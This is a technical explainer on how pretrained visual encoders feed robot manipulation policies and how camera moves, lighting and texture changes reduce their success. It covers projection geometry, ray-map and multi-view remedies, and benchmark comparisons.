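# Robustness of pretrained visual encoders in robot policies to changes in camera pose, lighting and texture, and how to test it

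## How a pretrained visual encoder feeds a robot policy

A robot policy is a learned function that maps camera images and joint readings to the robot's next movement. Engineers can train the whole function from scratch on recordings of one task, but a few dozen recordings provide very little data for learning to interpret images. Much of that skill, such as telling a mug from the table behind it, is the same in every task, so a common alternative is to start with a pretrained visual encoder, a neural network already trained on a large collection of images or video. The encoder converts each camera image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a much smaller network maps that vector to an action. Such a policy is robust to the extent that it still completes its task after changes to the image that leave the task the same, such as a bumped camera, different sunlight or a new tablecloth.

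Computer vision reused pretrained encoders in this way long before robotics did. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) asked why robotics had not adopted the practice and tested it in four simulated domains: indoor navigation, locomotion, a dexterous hand and a kitchen arm. Their encoders were pretrained on standard image datasets that contained no frames from those simulators. With the small sets of demonstrations they used, every pretrained encoder still outperformed one trained from scratch alongside the policy.

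### From camera frame to action

Suppose the camera delivers a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Many current encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches $P$ pixels wide gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches, so 16-pixel patches give 196. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size of the network. The encoder adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch sat. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

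These 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base size). In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. The last layer outputs 196 patch tokens, each tied to one place in the image, and the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. Because of this mixing, each output patch token depends on the entire image as well as on its own 16 by 16 pixels, so a bright reflection in one corner can alter the features of a mug in another.

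The older alternative is a convolutional network, usually a ResNet-50. It produces a grid of features with 2,048 channels, each responding to some visual pattern at every location.

Either way there are far more numbers than a small policy network can comfortably use. The Base transformer puts out 197 × 768, or about 151,000. Pooling condenses them. As Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, the usual choice is to keep only the class token of a transformer, or to average each channel of a convolutional network over the image. The policy then receives one vector of 768 or 2,048 numbers for the whole scene, task-relevant or not. (Some policies use a pooling step with trainable weights instead.)

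The policy network joins this vector to the robot's proprioception, meaning its joint positions and velocities, and computes an action, which might be a velocity for the hand or a small change in each joint angle. The network often has only a few layers, with two in the experiments of Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, and four in those of Tsagkas and colleagues. A single image doesn't show motion, so in some domains Parisi and colleagues fed their policies features from the last three frames. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, 60 times a second in the simulated tasks that Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) built for *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*.

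### Behaviour cloning

Most of the studies that compare encoders train the policy by behaviour cloning, which is imitation in its simplest form. A person or a scripted controller performs the task several times, and a computer records at every time step $t$ the image $o_t$, the proprioception $p_t$ and the action $a_t$. Training then adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. With a frozen encoder $f$ and a policy network $\pi_\theta$, the loss in Tsagkas and colleagues' formulation is

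$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(p_t,\,o_t,\,a_t)\sim\mathcal{T}}\,\big\lVert a_t - \pi_\theta\big(f(o_t),\,p_t\big)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

the squared distance between the demonstrated action and the policy's action, averaged over the set of demonstrations $\mathcal{T}$. Training changes only $\theta$, the weights of the policy network. To fine-tune, one lets the same loss change the weights of $f$ as well.

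This loss measures how well the policy copies each step, not whether the robot finishes the task, and it averages over only the recorded images. Tsagkas and colleagues used 25 demonstrations per task, each at most 175 steps long. That gives at most 4,375 images per task, all from one simulated scene in its standard appearance. The loss does not constrain what $\pi_\theta$ does with feature vectors unlike those of the recorded images. If the policy behaves sensibly under a new lamp, either $f$ maps the newly lit image to a vector close to that of a recorded image, or $\pi_\theta$ happens to be insensitive to the components that changed.

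### The encoder families

What $f$ keeps and discards depends on its training objective. Supervised encoders learn to classify photographs. The standard training set is ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million images, or its larger version with 21,000 categories.

Self-distillation trains an encoder without labels. In DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph. The student is trained to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The crops also differ in colour and blur, so the objective favours features that change little under these variations. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a patch-level task in which some patches are hidden from the student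 and it must match the teacher's tokens for them. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, enlarged both the model and the dataset, and found that patch tokens become less specific to their locations when training runs very long. They counter this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patch tokens close to those in an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder by masked autoencoding (MAE). They hid a random 75% of each image's patches and trained the encoder, together with a temporary decoder, to reconstruct the missing pixels. Xiao and colleagues applied this method to pictures of people handling objects and called the result MVP. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used it on a larger scale, training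 the encoder VC-1 on over 4,000 hours of first-person video plus ImageNet.

Contrastive image-text models learn from captioned images. For each batch of $N$ images and their captions, CLIP raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). SigLIP scores each pair separately, so its loss does not have to compare all pairs in the batch at once (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023).

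Some encoders were designed for robots but trained on human video, mainly Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of everyday activity. R3M, by Nair and colleagues, is trained to give frames close in time more similar features than frames far apart, and to relate those features to written descriptions of the activity. It also penalises large feature values to keep the vector sparse. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) presents VIP, which is trained so that the distance between the features of a frame and those of a goal image reflects how many steps remain to the goal.

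| Encoder | Objective | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Name the category | ImageNet-21k, 14 million labelled images |
| DINO | Self-distillation | ImageNet without labels, about 1.3 million images |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation, with masked patches | 142 million curated images |
| DINOv3 | As DINOv2, with Gram anchoring | About 1.7 billion curated web images, plus smaller sets |
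| MAE | Reconstruct hidden pixels | ImageNet without labels, about 1.3 million images |
| MVP | Reconstruct hidden pixels | 700,000 images of people handling objects; 4.5 million images in a later version |
| VC-1 | Reconstruct hidden pixels | 5.6 million images from first-person video and ImageNet |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 400 million image-text pairs from the web |
| SigLIP | Judge each image-text pair separately | Image-text pairs from the web |
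| R3M | Order in time, match to language | About 5 million Ego4D frames with descriptions |
| VIP | Distance to a goal image | About 5 million Ego4D frames |

Encoders with the same name can have different weights. Majumdar and colleagues tested the original CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, whereas Tsagkas and colleagues used a CLIP encoder trained on two billion pairs from the LAION dataset, so the two groups' "CLIP" results concern different networks.

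None of these objectives involves controlling a gripper, and some may conflict with what that control requires. Parisi and colleagues point out that an encoder for recognition should give the same output from any viewpoint, while a policy needs the exact position and orientation of objects. An encoder that discards pose information would be stable when the camera moves, but of little use for picking up objects.

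### Why researchers freeze the encoder

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for freezing the encoder's weights. Freezing stops the encoder from overfitting to the one setting in the training data, which preserves general features for the next task. It also saves memory and time, because training doesn't send gradients back through the largest part of the system. A third reason is that freezing helps researchers compare encoders, since with everything else held constant, a difference in success is evidence about the encoder. Majumdar and colleagues froze the encoders in their main comparison for this reason.

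Early results were good. With a frozen R3M encoder and only 20 demonstrations per task, Nair and colleagues trained a real robot arm to do tasks in a cluttered apartment, such as putting lettuce in a pan and folding a towel, with an average success rate above 50%. The larger hope was that an encoder trained on millions of varied scenes would help a policy trained in just one scene work in others. But Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) observed in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* that the early tests took place in surroundings very similar to those of the demonstrations. The tests showed that pretrained features let a policy learn from fewer demonstrations, but not whether they help it work in new surroundings.

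The encoder can also be fine-tuned or trained from scratch instead of frozen. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022) reports that a carefully built encoder trained from scratch is competitive with frozen ones, and that equally careful fine-tuning can sometimes do better than training from scratch. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023), Dasari, Srirama and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and policy together on 50 demonstrations per real-world task.

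Fine-tuning is also the usual practice in vision-language-action models, the large policies built on models that handle both pictures and text. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys this development. In these models an encoder, often of the SigLIP or DINOv2 type, still turns the image into patch tokens. A small adapter converts the tokens into the vector format that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the instruction as a step towards producing an action. The policy may then receive all the patch tokens rather than a single pooled vector. Fine-tuning on robot data has usually changed the encoder, the adapter and the language model together, so it is hard to trace a failure to any one of them.

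### Distribution shift and compounding error

Distribution shift means that the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. Here, the task and the movements that would solve it stay the same. Training-condition success is the policy's success rate under the conditions of the demonstrations. Object positions still vary between attempts, so it does not test memory alone. Shifted success is the same policy's success rate after a perturbation, without retraining. Burns and colleagues, for instance, evaluated every policy 11 times, once under training conditions and ten times with altered lighting, altered textures or added distractor objects.

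A small change in the features can have a large effect on a robot policy's outcome, because the policy works in a closed loop, where each action affects the next image. A classifier that labels one photograph at a time is less vulnerable, because an error on one photograph has no effect on the next. Suppose new lighting shifts the feature vector slightly, and the policy moves the hand a fraction of a millimetre too far to the left. The next image now differs from the demonstrations in both lighting and hand position. The demonstrator was never in that position, so the data contain no example of how to get back from it. The next action is likely to be worse, and the errors can build up. Nair and colleagues describe this drift away from the expert's states as a well-studied failure of behaviour cloning. It can occur with no visual change, but a visual change adds to it at every step.

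A toy model shows how much depends on the policy's response. Let $e_t$ be the hand's distance from the demonstrated path, let $b$ be the error that the shifted features add at each step, and let $g$ be the rate at which the policy amplifies (or, if negative, corrects) an existing error:

$$e_{t+1} = (1+g)\,e_t + b .$$

If $b$ = 0.1 mm and the deviation starts at zero, a policy that neither amplifies nor corrects the error leaves the hand 17.5 mm off after 175 steps. If the policy corrects 2% of the error at each step, the deviation levels off just below 5 mm. If it amplifies the error by 2% at each step, the hand ends up about 155 mm away and misses the object. These numbers are invented, and real errors do not all point the same way. But a lamp or a displaced camera stays in place for the whole attempt, so its effect is less likely to average out than random noise. Success is also usually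 yes-or-no. With a gripper that tolerates 10 mm, the 5 mm error results in success and the 17.5 mm error in failure. The size of a feature change alone is therefore a poor guide to how many failures it will cause.

### Rollouts and seeds

A rollout is one attempt at the task by a trained policy, from the starting position to success or the time limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed, and chance affects it at two points.

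The training seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the policy network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the demonstrations. Training with a new seed produces a new policy, which may be better or worse than the last even with the same encoder and data. The scene seed determines the random parts of a test episode, such as where the objects lie or which texture the table gets. Changing it tests the same policy in a different scene.

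For each encoder, Burns and colleagues trained policies on ten tasks, from two camera angles and with three training seeds, then ran the 11 evaluations on each of the resulting 60 policies. Running another hundred rollouts of one policy would measure that policy's performance more precisely, but it would not show how well the encoder works with another training seed. Using more training seeds would still not measure the variation between pretraining runs, because a downloaded frozen encoder has a single set of weights from one pretraining run.

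## What a moved camera does to the policy

When someone bumps a camera, nearly every pixel of its image changes, while the robot, the mug and the movement needed to pick it up stay the same. Training with a fixed camera gives a policy no examples of such a change. The geometry of projection determines how far the image shifts and how far the robot might miss as a result.

### From scene to pixel

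The pinhole model treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes. Take a point in the scene with coordinates $(X, Y, Z)$ measured from the camera, where $Z$ is the distance along the optical axis, the line through the middle of the image. The point appears at pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v .$$

Here $(c_u, c_v)$ is the image centre and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. These are the camera's intrinsics. Its extrinsics, a rotation $R$ and a translation $\mathbf{t}$, convert a position $\mathbf{x}$ in the robot's coordinates into camera coordinates:

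$$(X, Y, Z)^\top = R\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{t} .$$

To reach the mug, the robot needs $\mathbf{x}$, but the image gives only $u$ and $v$. If the camera never moves during training, the policy can learn $R$, $\mathbf{t}$ and $f$ as constants in its weights, and these constants will be wrong once the camera moves.

The focal length in pixels is $f = W / (2\tan(\alpha/2))$, where $W$ is the image width and $\alpha$ is the field of view, so a 224-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of about 194 pixels. A 5° yaw (sideways turn) of the camera moves a point at the image centre by $f \tan 5°$, or about 17 pixels, which is roughly the width of one 16-pixel patch in a vision transformer. The patch token that used to cover the mug now covers whatever was beside it, with its position embedding unchanged.

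Suppose the policy has learned that a given pixel corresponds to a fixed spot on the table. With the mug 1 m from the camera, the 5° yaw would make the policy reach about 9 cm to one side. A gripper that tolerates a 10 mm error could handle a yaw of only 0.6°, which shifts the image by 2 pixels.

This is close to a worst case. A policy could instead use the gap between the gripper and the mug in the image, which changes little under a small yaw because both move by nearly the same amount. But behaviour cloning doesn't force the policy to learn to use the gap. With a fixed camera, the mug's absolute pixel position predicts the demonstrated action just as well, since proprioception already gives the gripper's position.

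### Rotation, translation, distance and field of view

When a camera rotates about its own centre, how far a point shifts in the image depends on its position in the image but not on its distance from the camera. The 5° yaw that moves the image centre by 17 pixels moves a point near the edge by about 22. A 5° roll about the optical axis leaves the centre in place and moves the edge by 10 pixels. Only a strip at the border shows new parts of the scene, so software given the angle could undo the rotation by warping the image.

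Moving the camera sideways by a distance $b$ shifts a point in the image by $fb/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $Z$ is the point's depth. With a focal length of about 190 pixels, a 10 cm move shifts a mug at 1 m by 19 pixels but a wall at 2 m by only 10. The mug therefore moves relative to the wall behind it, and previously hidden parts of objects come into view. No single image warp can correct for this without the depth at each pixel.

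Moving the camera from 1 m to 1.2 m away from the mug shrinks the mug to 83% of its former size in the image, but shrinks the wall behind it only to 91%. Widening the field of view from 60° to 70° shrinks both to 82%. In either case, a policy that judges the mug's distance by its apparent size would reach roughly 20 cm too far along the camera's line of sight.

Tests often move the camera around the scene while keeping it pointed at the middle. The mug then stays near the image centre, but left and right in the image no longer correspond to the same directions for the robot. After a 15° move, a hand that travels 10 cm in the direction that was correct before ends up 2.6 cm from its target.

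*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) suggests how much an error of direction alone can reduce a policy's success. The experiment turned a simulated robot's command frame by 15°, which changes the direction of its movements but leaves the first camera image unchanged. One of the policies tested, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0.5, fell from 108 successes in 120 attempts to 25 when it carried out 50 predicted movements before using a new image. With only 10 movements between images, it fell from 114 to 83. Using new images more often let the policy correct only part of the error.

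### Why features that ignore the viewpoint are not enough

Suppose an image shows only a mug on a plain table. Moving the camera 5 cm to the left gives the same picture as moving the mug 5 cm to the right. An encoder whose features stay the same wherever the camera is would therefore also produce the same features wherever the mug is, and a policy that must output a position couldn't determine where to reach. Parisi and colleagues pointed out this conflict between recognition and control.

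If the robot arm is in view, a moved camera looks different from a moved mug because it shifts both the arm and the mug in the image. An encoder could then discard the camera's position and still keep the mug's position relative to the arm, which is what the policy needs. But general-purpose encoders are not trained to distinguish camera movement from object movement, and many camera placements leave much of the arm out of view.

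*RayViT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this argument. It trained policies on several cameras at once and added a loss that pulls the features of the different views together. The extra loss brought no stable gain for a policy that received only images, but it helped consistently when the features also carried information about each camera's position.

### How much success a moved camera costs

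In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models on perturbed versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the camera test, they changed only the external camera, moving it up to twice as far away, shifting it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turning it on the spot by 2° to 10°. They call their perturbations modest, but that describes the 2° to 10° turns much better than the 15° to 75° shifts.

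| Policy | Wrist camera | Success, original view (%) | Success, external camera moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 76.5 | 1.1 |
| NORA | No | 87.9 | 4.0 |
| WorldVLA | No | 79.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external view only | No | 95.3 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1 | 59.7 |
| π0 | Yes | 94.2 | 15.8 |
| π0-FAST | Yes | 85.5 | 66.4 |

The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, make the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and a training recipe. The version with a wrist camera lost 37 points, and the one without lost 79. (On the final benchmark, from which Fei and colleagues removed the easiest cases, the two scored 56.4% and 10.4%.)

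A wrist camera seems to work largely as a fallback when the external camera moves. The wrist image stayed as it was in training, so the policy still had one familiar input. Its better performance does not mean that it interpreted the displaced external view any better. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues replaced the external image with a black frame, and three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts from the wrist view alone.

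The encoders in the OpenVLA family were fine-tuned, so we can infer little about frozen encoders from these results. OpenVLA combines SigLIP and DINOv2, and both were trained further on more than 970,000 robot recordings. The results show that fine-tuning, even on such a large and varied dataset, did not remove the sensitivity to camera pose.

Scores with a moved camera had risen by 2026. The best in the *ΔWAM* (2026) comparison were 75.8% for Cosmos Policy, which adapts a video-generation model to control, and 75.4% for π0.5. Both were still more than 20 points below the same policies' scores with the original view. The paper's own policy had the highest success rate across all perturbations combined, 87.8%, but reached only 60.9% with a moved camera.

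RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark of two-armed tasks with the same kinds of perturbation, is harder. π0.5 did best there under camera changes, scoring 45.6%, down from 78.4% in the original setting. The *ΔWAM* policy dropped from 92.2% to 19.1%.

Small differences in such tables deserve caution. *ΔWAM* lists π0 twice on LIBERO-Plus, with a success rate under camera changes of 13.8% in one row and 61.0% in another marked as a rerun. With the original view, the two rows differ by only 3 points. The 47-point gap between two runs of nominally the same model is larger than most of the gaps between different models.

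### Wrist camera and external camera

One reason to expect a wrist camera to tolerate more rotation than an external camera is that it works closer to the object. If a camera turns by an angle $\theta$ and the policy doesn't account for it, the policy misjudges the sideways position of an object at distance $Z$ by about $Z \tan\theta$. For a 10° rotation, this error is 18 cm at 1 m but 1.8 cm at 10 cm, and it shrinks as the hand approaches the object. A wrist camera also keeps its position relative to the gripper when the arm moves or when someone knocks the external camera's tripod.

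Moving the camera affected some policies much more than others in a test by Hwang and colleagues. They rotated the wrist camera by 10° for three publicly released policies, with 120 simulated attempts each. X-VLA went from 116 successes to 113 and τ0-VLA from 116 to 114, but π0.5 fell from 108 to 63. π0.5 had 83 successes at 5° and 23 at 20°.

X-VLA was sensitive to the external camera instead. It had 101 successes with the camera rotated by 2°, 56 with it shifted by 10 cm, and 10 with it rotated by 10°. The pinhole formula suggests this order, since a 10 cm shift moves the image of an object 1 m away about as much as a 6° rotation. X-VLA also outputs absolute target positions for the hand, so it has to convert camera images into robot coordinates.

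π0.5 shows how little one camera's result says about another's. It did well on LIBERO-Plus, where only the external camera moves, and badly with a rotated wrist camera. Each of these policies is a single released set of weights, so the differences may come from the training data or the particular training run as much as from the design. In practice, anyone who deploys such a policy has to test each camera separately.

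### Giving the policy the camera's position

If the policy fails because $R$, $\mathbf{t}$ and $f$ have changed, an obvious remedy is to supply their new values. A Plücker ray map does this for every pixel. Each pixel $\mathbf{p} = (u, v, 1)^\top$ receives light along one line in space, and six numbers identify that line. With $K$ the matrix of the camera's intrinsics, Wang and colleagues compute

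$$\mathbf{o} = -R^\top \mathbf{t}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{R^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{p}}{\lVert R^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{p}\rVert_2}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = [\,\mathbf{d},\ \mathbf{o}\times\mathbf{d}\,] .$$

The vector $\mathbf{o}$ is the camera's position and $\mathbf{d}$ is the ray's direction, both in fixed world coordinates. The cross product $\mathbf{o}\times\mathbf{d}$, called the moment, stays the same if any other point on the ray replaces $\mathbf{o}$. Together with $\mathbf{d}$, it determines the line the ray lies on. Moving the camera without turning it changes only the moments, while turning it changes the directions too. A wider field of view spreads the directions out.

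RayViT feeds these numbers into a pretrained DINOv3 encoder in four steps:

1. It averages the ray map over each image patch, which gives one set of six numbers per patch token.
2. A small network expands the six numbers to the length of a token and adds them to the patch token before the first layer.
3. A learned vector gathers information from all the ray features through attention and takes the place of the usual class token.
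4. During training, an extra loss pulls the class tokens of the external cameras towards that of the wrist camera.

The additions contain about 4 million weights, compared with 21.6 million in the encoder. Training updates both sets of weights together, so the encoder is fine-tuned rather than frozen.

Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and then moved the two external cameras at random. The policy's success rate fell from 42.5% to 24.0% without ray maps, and from 39.8% to 37.3% with them. Ray maps therefore lowered success by nearly 3 points under training conditions but raised it by 13 points when the cameras were moved.

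The policy with ray maps still reached 29.2% success with moved cameras when it was trained from scratch instead of from DINOv3 weights, compared with 24.0% for the pretrained policy without ray maps. In this test, giving the policy the camera's position improved robustness to viewpoint more than pretraining did. With another pretrained encoder, EUPE, ray maps raised success with moved cameras from 18.9% to 33.3%, but this was still 11 points below the policy's success rate under its training conditions.

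The averages come mainly from tasks such as opening drawers, turning taps and pressing buttons. On the four pick-and-place tasks, neither policy succeeded more than 18% of the time, even with the cameras in their original places. The RoboCasa results therefore provide little evidence about whether ray maps are accurate enough for grasping.

A test on a real arm is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues replaced one of two external cameras with another in a very different pose and ran 20 attempts on each of four tasks. The image-only policy fell from an average of 2.44 completed stages per attempt to 0.91, and the policy with ray maps fell from 2.81 to 2.69. However, the test covered only one new camera pose.

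Ray maps require someone to measure the pose of every camera relative to the robot, and to measure it again after each move. They therefore suit a planned relocation better than an unnoticed bump, after which the map would still describe the old pose. They also give an object's direction but not its distance. A policy trained with one fixed camera would always receive the same ray map, so it could not learn to use it. RayViT trains with three cameras, one on the moving hand, which may be why it works without a large collection of viewpoints.

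Jiang, Ji and colleagues had already given policies ray maps in 2025, in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, and combined them with training on many camera poses. In the version that they found most effective, a separate network processes the ray map, and its output joins the image features only after the image encoder. Three later groups compared this method with their own:

- Wang and colleagues ran it without the many training views. It scored 21.8% with the original cameras and 21.4% with moved ones, so it hardly dropped but was poor throughout.
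- Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026), in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, trained it on ten views. In a block-lifting task it reached 46% from new views, whereas an ordinary ImageNet encoder without camera information reached 77%.
- Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, trained it with randomly placed cameras. It averaged 43.4% over three tasks, about the same as their policy without any camera information (44.1%).

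All three groups compared their own method with their own version of a rival one. In Jeong and colleagues' test, the rival method also did worse than the ordinary encoder on the training views (72% against 97%), which suggests a general training problem, not only a problem with new viewpoints. Still, none of the three found a clear benefit from adding ray maps after the encoder, so how the camera's position enters the network appears to matter.

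### Training on more views

Another remedy is to train on images from many camera poses, so that the policy can no longer treat the pose as a constant. This requires no camera measurements when the robot is in use. It is easy to do in simulation, where a computer can replay recorded movements and render them from new positions. Fei and colleagues built over 20,000 recordings this way, also varying lighting, backgrounds and other factors. After further training on them, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes.

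That is well above the best score in the 2026 comparison, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5°. The result shows that a policy can fill small gaps between familiar views. Jeong and colleagues tested much larger gaps. They placed 25 cameras over a range of 180° horizontally and 30° vertically, trained on ten of them and tested on the other 15. A policy with an ordinary ImageNet encoder, fine-tuned on the ten views, gave these results:

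| Task | Success, training views (%) | Success, new views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Stack three blocks | 64.0 | 23.7 |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 55.5 | 9.7 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 57.0 | 8.7 |
| Load a coffee machine | 63.0 | 0.4 |

Ten views were nearly enough for lifting a block but barely helped with inserting a coffee pod, so the number of views a policy needs depends on how much precision the task requires as well as the range of camera positions.

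On a real robot, each extra view requires another camera or another round of recording. View synthesis is meant to avoid this by generating the extra images. Jeong and colleagues recorded two real tasks with one camera and used ZeroNVS, a model that renders a scene from a new viewpoint given a single photograph, to produce 26 further views, all within 5° and 5 cm of the original in each direction. They trained on four of the views and tested on others.

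The ordinary encoder averaged 3% on picking and placing a block from the new views, and 0% on putting a block in a drawer. Jeong and colleagues' method, which used the same synthetic images, reached 63% and 85%. So the generated views were useful but did not make an ordinary encoder robust by themselves. A single photograph doesn't show the hidden sides of objects, so the view-synthesis model has to invent them. Jeong and colleagues caution that part of the robustness they measured may come from that model.

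### Working in the robot's coordinates

With a depth camera the policy can recover exactly what the projection removed. If the depth at a pixel is $Z$, then

$$\mathbf{x} = R^\top\left(Z K^{-1}\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{t}\right)$$

is the position of that piece of the scene in the robot's coordinates, and it is the same from every viewpoint. A set of such positions is a point cloud. Some policies take the point cloud itself as input, but then they give up encoders pretrained on billions of images.

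Nakura and colleagues keep the image encoder, a DINOv2 fine-tuned to share information between cameras, and use depth only to label each patch token with the robot-frame position of the patch's central pixel. They also label the tokens for the gripper and the planned movements with robot-frame positions. Rotary position encoding uses these labels to rotate the numbers in each token's attention vectors by angles proportional to its coordinates, so the attention between two tokens depends on the difference between their positions. This gives the policy direct access to where the door handle is relative to the gripper, however the camera is placed.

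They compared this with other designs on a simulated cabinet-opening task. The score is the angle to which the policy opened the door, as a percentage of the angle an expert controller reached. For the two columns with random cameras, the training cameras were also placed at random.

| Position information | Fixed camera | Random cameras | Random cameras, wider range than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
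| Position in the image only | 59.1 | 39.5 | not listed |
| Plücker ray maps | 63.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Images redrawn from fixed virtual cameras | 59.1 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| Point cloud | 50.9 | 43.9 | not listed |
| Robot-frame position of each token | 69.1 | 64.4 | 51.4 |

Robot-frame positions did best in every column, and also on moving a can (96.7%, against 68.0% for ray maps). On an assembly task that needs more precision, the redrawn images did slightly better (32.0% against 29.3%). Redrawing uses the same depth information to produce a picture from a standard viewpoint, but leaves holes where the real cameras had no view, and such images are rare in the data used to pretrain encoders.

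The choice of encoder mattered much less here. Over the three tasks, a small ResNet averaged 57.2%, a frozen DINOv2 58.9% and the full design 63.5%. Pooling all tokens into one vector lowered the score by more than 20 points. Policies trained only in simulation also opened real microwave doors from randomly chosen camera positions. Over 30 trials each, the robot-frame design did better than both ray maps and redrawn images.

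These gains depend on a calibrated depth camera, both in training and in use. The policy tolerated the calibration errors that Nakura and colleagues expect in practice, about 1 cm and 1°, but its performance tended to fall as they added noise to the depth values. Shiny and transparent objects would be difficult, because many depth sensors return poor values for them. Even this policy lost 13 points when the cameras moved outside the training range.

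Three-dimensional input alone does not guarantee robustness. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that receives a point map, an image in which each pixel holds a 3D position instead of a colour. Its success rate dropped from 42.1% to 20.8% when they moved the cameras, about as much as with ordinary images. The success rate of Adapt3R, which attaches image features to 3D points measured relative to the gripper, dropped from 41.7% to 28.5%. Moving a camera may leave the coordinates of a visible point unchanged, but it changes which surfaces are visible and where they fall in the image grid. In Nakura and colleagues' study, the point-cloud policy lost only 7 percentage points, but it trained on random viewpoints and received a perfect outline of the cabinet from the simulator.

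### Changing what the policy predicts

Jeong and colleagues look for invariance elsewhere. They don't require the features of a whole scene to match across cameras, only the features that describe how the scene changes when the robot acts. Their method first learns a latent action, a short vector $z$ that summarises the change between two frames:

1. An encoder turns a frame and a slightly later frame from the same camera into features.
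2. One network infers $z$ from the two sets of features. Another must predict the later features from the earlier ones and $z$, so $z$ has to contain what changed.
3. A further loss pulls two latent actions together, whichever cameras they come from, to the degree that the robot's recorded movements were similar.
4. A final network learns to predict $z$ from the current frame alone, and it then serves as the visual encoder of an ordinary policy.

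This avoids the problem with features that ignore the viewpoint. The quantity that has to match across cameras is tied to the robot's movement, which the policy must output anyway, so training does not reward the encoder for discarding the mug's position.

In the five simulated tasks, Jeong and colleagues' method raised the fine-tuned encoder's success on new views from 77% to 95% for lifting and from 24% to 54% for stacking. Success on precise tasks improved but stayed low, at 20% for the square nut and 13% for the coffee machine. With a frozen encoder, the method reached 61% on lifting but only 7% on stacking, so it mostly needs fine-tuning. When cameras were outside the range of the training grid, lifting stayed at 93% but the coffee task failed completely. The method doesn't need depth or camera measurements, but it does need the robot's actions and recordings of the same movements from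 several cameras, which rules out most internet video.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy's output. The policy predicts a rotation along with each movement. The movement is expressed in the rotated frame, and the same rotation converts it back to the robot's usual coordinates. This requires no extra sensors, calibration or labels. The policy reached 69.7% under the camera changes of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT in the paper's table. It is not obvious why the method helps with moved cameras, since the policy receives no information about the camera's position, but the improvement suggests that some of the loss arises after the visual encoder.

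*Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to predict, in pixels, the future paths of four points on the gripper in the images from two cameras mounted on the hand. Triangulation then converts these paths into a movement in space by finding where the two cameras' lines of sight to each point meet. The network no longer has to learn the conversion from pixels to robot coordinates, because the calibration supplies it. But the method needs two calibrated cameras with overlapping views, and an error in their measured positions directly causes an error in the movement.

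## What changed lighting and surface texture do to the policy

Moving the camera shifts a mug to different pixels in the image, whereas switching on a lamp or replacing the tablecloth changes pixel values but leaves the mug in the same place. A simple model of reflection explains how these values change and why we can't always tell from an image whether the light or the surface has changed.

### How light and surface combine in one pixel

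For one colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), the light that a point in the scene sends to the camera is roughly

$$I_c = \rho_c\,\big(A_c + V D_c \max(0,\ \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l})\big) + V S_c .$$

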